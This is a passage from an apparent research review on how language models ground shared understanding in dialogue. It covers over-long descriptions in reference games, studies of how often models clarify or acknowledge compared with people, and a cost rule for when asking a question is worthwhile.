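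The study doesn't show that uncertainty causes the extra words. Hard questions could cause both, and a longer answer might also make a model less certain of its wording because it can be phrased in more ways. The results also don't carry over directly to reference games, because a model that lists three costumes doesn't know the answer, while a director knows which basket is the target and can be unsure only about what it sees or what the matcher will understand.

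If that kind of doubt kept GPT-5.2's descriptions long, they should have been longest for baskets that resembled others. The published averages cover whole rounds, so they can't show whether length varied with difficulty. Doubt also doesn't explain well why GPT-5's descriptions in Jones and colleagues' tangram game were still long once the mistakes had almost stopped. Shortening descriptions would not necessarily remove the doubt either, since the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested made answers more confident but less often correct.

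### What listeners infer from extra detail

The listener in Degen and colleagues' formula takes every word literally, so a detail that fits the target at least as well as it fits the other objects can never lower the chance of picking the target. People also ask themselves why the speaker mentioned a detail, which is how Grice thought excess information could mislead.

Dale and Reiter give the example of a room with one table. Someone who hears "Sit by the brown wooden table" may wonder why the colour and the wood matter. A speaker who says "Sit by the newly painted table" wants the listener to infer that they should keep their elbows off it. Extra detail is a problem when the listener draws an inference the speaker didn't intend. This can happen even with a short description. If there is only one dog around, "Look at the pit bull" may suggest that the animal is dangerous, although it is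 just one word longer than "Look at the dog".

People often add redundant words, and their listeners mostly don't seem to mind. Dale and Reiter acknowledged this and suggested that Grice's maxims may only approximate a more general rule: when a speaker uses an unexpected phrase, the listener looks for a reason. On this view, "the white bird" is harmless even when "white" is unnecessary, because it is what people usually say. They called for experiments to test the idea.

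Metzing and Brennan's *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), a study of what happens when a speaker abandons a name agreed on with a listener, fits Dale and Reiter's suggestion well. Listeners were slower to look at a familiar object when the partner who had named it used a new expression than when a new partner, who had no agreement to break, used the same new expression. Metzing and Brennan concluded that listeners expect a partner to keep to the established term unless the partner means something different by the change.

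The same expectation could make added detail confusing. In the fourth round of one basket session, GPT-5.2 added that the picnic basket was more like a little suitcase than a tote. A person who had already found that basket three times might reasonably wonder whether the director now meant a different one. This inference goes beyond Metzing and Brennan's result, because their speakers replaced the old expression, while GPT-5.2 kept most of its description and added to it. The falling accuracy in the sessions with human matchers can't show how much new wording confused people, because the model also described baskets in the wrong order.

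New wording is not always a problem. Hua and colleagues examined 30 games and found that 15% of the changes people made to their descriptions switched to a different feature. One description of a hammer changed from a tool for fixing things around the house to a tool for building things. Such a switch may slow the listener briefly without causing an error.

A model that repeats the same long description word for word is therefore less likely to mislead its partner than one that keeps adding to it. The partner has come to expect the repetition, so it mostly wastes time. When the model adds a new detail, the partner may try to work out why.

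### When redundancy is worth its length

Extra detail is easiest to justify when a speaker first mentions an object that has no agreed name. The speaker doesn't yet know which words will work, and a second feature gives the matcher another way to find the target. Extra detail is also useful when objects look alike, provided that it separates them. If two baskets both have lids and handles, mentioning those features only lengthens the description, but the width of a band below the rim may distinguish them.

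Whether extra words are a fault also depends on how serious an error would be. Suppose a 19-word description succeeds 99 times in 100 and a three-word name succeeds 97 times. Over a hundred references, the longer description takes 1,600 more words and prevents two mistakes, or 800 words per mistake. Two people can sort out a misplaced basket in far fewer words, but 800 words would be well worth it to avoid handing a patient the wrong medicine. Neither Engelhardt and colleagues nor Degen and colleagues varied how serious the errors were, so this argument rests on arithmetic rather than on an observed change in what speakers do.

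After several successes with the same partner, these reasons mostly no longer apply. The name works, the matcher has already told the basket apart from its neighbours, and a mistake does little harm. A speaker could still have reason to return to a full description, for example if the matcher hesitates or someone new takes over. GPT-5.2 gave full descriptions without any such sign of trouble.

Word count alone cannot show that a speaker has broken the Maxim of Quantity, because the maxim concerns information, not length. "The dalmatian" and "the dog" both have two words, but if there is only one dog, "the dalmatian" gives more information than the listener needs. A speaker can also use many words to give very little information, which is a fault of Manner. The amount of information required also depends on the partner, as with the tangrams.

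A better test would cut the lids and the lining from a fourth-round message and show the shorter version to a matcher who has been through the same three rounds. If matchers find the basket just as often and just as quickly, they did not need those details. If they make more mistakes, at least some of the extra length was useful. The test would need people as well as models as matchers, because a person may need a detail that a copy of GPT-5.2 can do without.

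## Whether models check understanding too much or too little

GPT-5.2 kept confirming baskets it had already matched several times, at least when Zeng and colleagues told it to encourage confirmation. Researchers who studied other kinds of conversation found almost the opposite, that models usually act as if they already know what the other person wants and seldom ask. Both findings can be right if "checking" covers more than one behaviour, or if models behave differently from task to task.

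### Conversations in which people check

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate money. Each conversation has an expert (the supporter, teacher or persuader). The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to each of the expert's turns, told it to play that role, and compared its message with what the person had written at that point. GPT-4 then labelled three acts in both sets of messages:

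- A clarification asks what the partner meant.
- An acknowledgement does nothing except signal understanding, as in "I see".
- A follow-up question asks for more about something the speaker has already understood.

"OK" sounds natural before a follow-up question but odd before a clarification. In one lesson, a student compared being class leader to being a president or mayor, and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated the student on the responsibility.

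| Percentage of the expert's messages | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: follow-up questions | 27.9 | 10.8 |
| Emotional support: acknowledgements | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| Emotional support: clarifications | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| English lessons: follow-up questions | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| English lessons: acknowledgements | 16.6 | 5.7 |
| English lessons: clarifications | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Persuasion: follow-up questions | 8.2 | 1.7 |
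| Persuasion: acknowledgements | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Persuasion: clarifications | 0.3 | 0.0 |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. The gap in acknowledgements is partly due to length. A reply that begins "I understand" and continues with a paragraph of advice doesn't count as an acknowledgement, because it does more than acknowledge. People in a chat often send "I see" on its own, but a model that answers every message at length rarely will.

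The researchers also measured whether the model used these acts in the same places as the person, using Cohen's kappa, a score where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 averaged about 0.11 for follow-up questions and acknowledgements, and almost exactly 0 for clarifications. People don't agree perfectly about when to check either, and averaged about 0.38 when the researchers compared them with each other on the emotional support conversations.

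### What training does to questions

To find out where the gap comes from, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in the two usual stages and tested it repeatedly during training. Training on example answers did not change its agreement with people. During preference optimisation, agreement fell steadily for all three acts (correlations between −0.70 and −0.89). The preference data help explain the fall, because only 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones, so the training mildly discouraged asking questions.

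The rates only partly fit this, since it would predict fewer checks of every kind. In the emotional support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages after the first stage to 16.0% after the second, while acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. Clarifications also rose, but stayed below 1%. The training seems to have misplaced checks more than it removed them. In a set of Llama models trained on human preferences, the frequency of the three acts fell by 7% or 12%, depending on the method, while agreement with people fell by about 40% with both methods.

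The researchers then prompted GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary, ask follow-up questions to keep the conversation going, and acknowledge what the other person said. Follow-up questions rose from 10.8% of its messages to 42.3%, about one and a half times the rate for people. Agreement on where to ask them rose from 0.12 to 0.26. The researchers called this improvement minimal, but it is larger than that suggests. Agreement on when to clarify, however, dropped slightly below chance.

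### Logs of real use

The emotional support study used a model as a stand-in for a person, whereas *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) looked at how real people talk with chatbots. Two of its datasets, WildChat and logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat, contain conversations with OpenAI models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant. A small OpenAI model labelled the turns.

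| Percentage of turns | Users of a chatbot | Chatbots | Users of a human assistant | Human assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Giving more than the partner asked for | 0 | 45 | not reported | 5 |
| Correcting a misunderstanding | 18 | not reported | 3 | not reported |

The researchers' main result is that models were three times less likely to clarify than their own users were. Human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the models' rate alone doesn't show that they ask less than a person in the same job. How often users had to correct the chatbot is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the chatbot had more reasons to ask than the human assistants did. That comparison is still rough, because people brought different tasks to the three systems.

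In this study, chatbots also acknowledged too much, whereas in the earlier one GPT-3.5 acknowledged too little. The difference is largely due to how the studies defined acknowledgement. In this one, an acknowledgement could be part of a longer reply, and repeating some of the partner's message counted, as when an assistant says it can help write a story before writing one. By this definition, a matcher who repeats the whole description of a basket is also acknowledging it.

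Users who signalled a misunderstanding early in a conversation were more likely to signal another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's first turn signalled a misunderstanding was 12%. After one such turn, the chance that the next turn would also signal one was 30%. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. A misunderstanding may cause the next one, but a difficult request or an exacting user would produce the same pattern. Conversations that started well also tended to continue well, as they would if some requests were easier than others.

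The researchers turned the logs into a benchmark called RIFTS, with 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They trained a model to predict, from the request alone, what the user would do after getting an answer. An assistant gets credit for asking a follow-up question if the user would build on the answer, for asking a clarifying question if the user would correct the answer or clear something up, and for asking neither if the user would do none of these. For example, "I need to remove a heart" calls for a question, but a request to convert one data type to another in the Rust programming language does not.

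Seven widely used models averaged 23%. They scored 96% on requests that needed no question and about 2% on the rest, so they almost never asked anything. It is less certain that they should have asked about all the rest. The predictor was only modestly better than guessing (0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5), although the researchers kept only requests that it had classified correctly and with high confidence. "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing a clarifying question, but a general answer would help most people who ask it. Under the principle of least collaborative effort, an answer that the user can easily correct may take less joint work than a question.

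### Answering before the request is complete

Answering first is a worse idea when later turns will change the task. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. A model that answers this message has to make up every number, because the user only reveals later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

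Fifteen models did the same tasks with the full instructions in one message and with the instructions split across a conversation. Performance averaged 39% lower in the conversations. With all the pieces in a single list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions was not the main cause of the drop.

On the programming and arithmetic tasks, models scored 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first tried in the last fifth. They could answer again after each new piece of the instruction, but later answers seem to have kept assumptions from earlier ones. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction. The models chose when to answer, so part of the difference in scores may come from the kinds of problems they waited on.

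Longer replies also went with worse results. In the programming task, conversations with the shortest replies scored 55.3 and those with the longest scored 42.5. Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model can later treat as something the user said. If so, describing too much can mislead the model as well as waste the reader's time.

When the user restated everything they had said so far in each message, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached with the complete instruction. Such repetition would be tiresome between two people, but it can help with a model that loses track of the conversation.

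The models in these three studies date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may ask more often. Unlike real users, the simulated users always supplied all the missing information eventually, whether or not the model asked.

### Routine signals and particular doubts

The two sets of findings are compatible if routine confirmation and useful questioning depend on different abilities. A model can write "I've placed it, is that right?" after any placement, without detecting anything about the partner and with no extra effort. A useful clarifying question depends on detecting a specific source of doubt, such as two baskets that both have a dark band or a user who has not named a city. A model that could produce routine confirmations but not detect such doubts would confirm too often and ask too few useful questions in the same conversation.

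Chatbots in the logs showed this combination. They acknowledged too often and left most of the clarifying to their users. Similarly, in the prompt experiment, telling GPT-3.5 to check raised the number of checks but did not help it find the places where people clarified. In RIFTS, a small Llama model's score rose to 54% when a predictor picked out the requests that needed a question and the model was then prompted to ask one. This method had an advantage, because a similar predictor had selected the test requests. Still, the model could evidently ask a question once something else had identified which requests needed one.

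Poelitz and colleagues observed both problems in one task. In their benchmark, a helper who can see a target pattern tells a worker which four of 24 similar-looking pieces to use and where to put them. The same pieces return in four puzzles. GPT-4.1 played one role and a person played the other, and 40 people took part in all. In half of the sessions, the helper could see the worker's progress.

Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see what the worker was doing. Without that shared view, they clarified and corrected less often, and acceptances dominated the conversation, whereas earlier studies of people found that partners who lose a shared view compensate by checking more. As worker, the model typically announced each placement, repeated the description and asked what to do next. Once, when the model was the helper and the person asked "is that right?", it replied that it couldn't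 see the person's progress, then described the next piece. The model could have resolved that specific doubt by asking what was on the board.

When the view was shared, the model asked fewer clarifying questions from one puzzle to the next, as people do. Poelitz and colleagues did not test pairs of people, so they compared the model with published studies, some of which used speech. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition, and the researchers limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1.

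Misunderstandings can be hard to detect even with a full transcript. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) studied chats in which people helped each other with the Ubuntu operating system. Models found misunderstandings that the speakers had pointed out, but struggled with subtler ones. In one chat, a helper suggested a command preceded by the word "try", and the other person typed "try" as part of the command. An error message later revealed the mistake, but GPT-4o's explanation missed it. Detecting every misunderstanding is a demanding standard, since human annotators also often disagreed about where they occurred.

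A simpler account of the contradiction is that models in the basket task confirmed because their instructions said so, and models in the other studies answered because nobody told them otherwise. The prompt experiment supports this account for the number of checks, but it doesn't explain why the added checks were so often in the wrong places. In the follow-up to the basket study, Zeng and colleagues told the matcher to ask when a description could fit several baskets, which is the right condition for asking. GPT-5.5 still confirmed routinely, but this is weak evidence because the matcher's form still had a question field.

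Models' inability to notice what is unclear can also change. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 became more selective when the researchers encouraged it more strongly to ask about missing details.

The rates in these studies can't be compared directly. A supporter asks follow-up questions partly to show concern. A director knows exactly which basket is the target, whereas someone who asks for help with a CV may not have decided what should go in it. Asking for a missing fact, as in the snowball problem, differs from confirming something the partner has already said. Researchers could make a closer comparison with the basket transcripts by marking the baskets that human matchers asked about and testing whether model matchers asked about the same ones.

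### When a question is worth asking

A person or system that wants to check selectively can compare two costs. Let p be the chance of a misunderstanding, C the cost of the error it would cause, and A the cost of asking. Then it makes sense to ask when

p × C > A

In *Grounding Criterion*, Horvitz and Paek (2000) used decision theory to formalize the same idea, seeking an explicit method for setting the grounding criterion. They illustrated their account with a prototype spoken receptionist. In the simple rule above, the criterion is 1 − A/C, and partners can move on once they are at least that sure they have understood each other.

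The numbers in this table are invented. In the basket rows, the costs are the partners' combined time.

| | Cost of an error | Cost of asking | Chance of error | Expected loss without asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A basket in round 1 | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 25% | 15 seconds | yes |
| The same basket in round 4 | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 2% | 1.2 seconds | no |
| A non-refundable flight, with a date the assistant has inferred | $600 | $0.50 | 2% | $12 | yes |
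| The same flight after the user has confirmed the date | $600 | $0.50 | 0.05% | $0.30 | no |

The partners need to be 83% sure of the basket and 99.9% sure of the flight, so a 2% chance of error easily justifies a question about the flight but not one about the basket. But even an irreversible booking doesn't justify asking the same thing twice when nothing has changed.

The rule holds only if a question always catches the error. If it catches only a share d of errors, the condition becomes d × p × C > A. If the matcher's question in round 1 would reveal only half of the mistakes, the expected saving drops to 7.5 seconds, which is less than the ten seconds the question takes. If the matcher asks whether the basket has lids when both candidates have lids, d is zero and the question is useless, however uncertain the matcher is. To find a question with a high d, the matcher has to know what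 the doubt is about.

The user bears most of the burden of asking. A model that ignored that burden would ask whenever it had any doubt, while one trained on data that penalise questions would behave as if asking were very burdensome. A prompt or a round of training could therefore push a model from one extreme to the other without improving its estimate of p. To follow the rule well, a model needs a good estimate of p as well as sensible values for the burdens it weighs.

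Brennan and Hulteen proposed in 1995 that a system should adjust its feedback to the grounding criterion. This applies to how strongly the system confirms as well as to whether it asks at all. A matcher can put a familiar basket in the slot and type "done". Before buying the flight, an assistant should repeat the date and wait for a yes, much as callers to directory enquiries repeated telephone numbers.

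### How questions change what users check

Assistants now ask clarifying questions more often, and a question can affect more than the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people. Each asked an assistant for help with three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or booking a trip. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The researchers assembled the answers from paragraphs that language models generated in advance. Two of the three answers each person saw broke one of the stated requirements.

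In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, and then recommend a self-install lock that matched the user's preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
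| Answers with a mistake accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Mistakes that participants named when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions felt better understood, spent less time reading, and accepted more answers unchanged, whether right or wrong. The difference in how often they named the mistake could be due to chance. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ reliably either, so they seem to have felt that this task was settled, not that the assistant was more reliable overall.

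Part of the higher acceptance was reasonable, because participants who got no questions received options chosen at random and more often asked for changes on grounds of taste (19% of answers, against 11%). Taste explains less of the difference within the group that had answered questions. In that group, 37% named the mistake when it concerned a part of the decision the assistant had not asked about, almost the same as in the group without questions, but only 23% did when it concerned a part the assistant had asked about. The experiment can't show whether the question itself or the better-fitting answer made people less careful, because the two always came together.

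If questions do make people check less, asking costs more than the few seconds it takes. Suppose that confirming the date of the flight makes the user one percentage point more likely to overlook a different $600 mistake, such as the wrong airport. The question then costs $6.50 instead of 50 cents. It is still worth asking if the chance of a wrong date is 2%, because it saves $12 on average, but not if the chance is 1%, because it then saves only $6. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run additional checks on the parts of an answer they have asked about, and show users which requirements they have checked.
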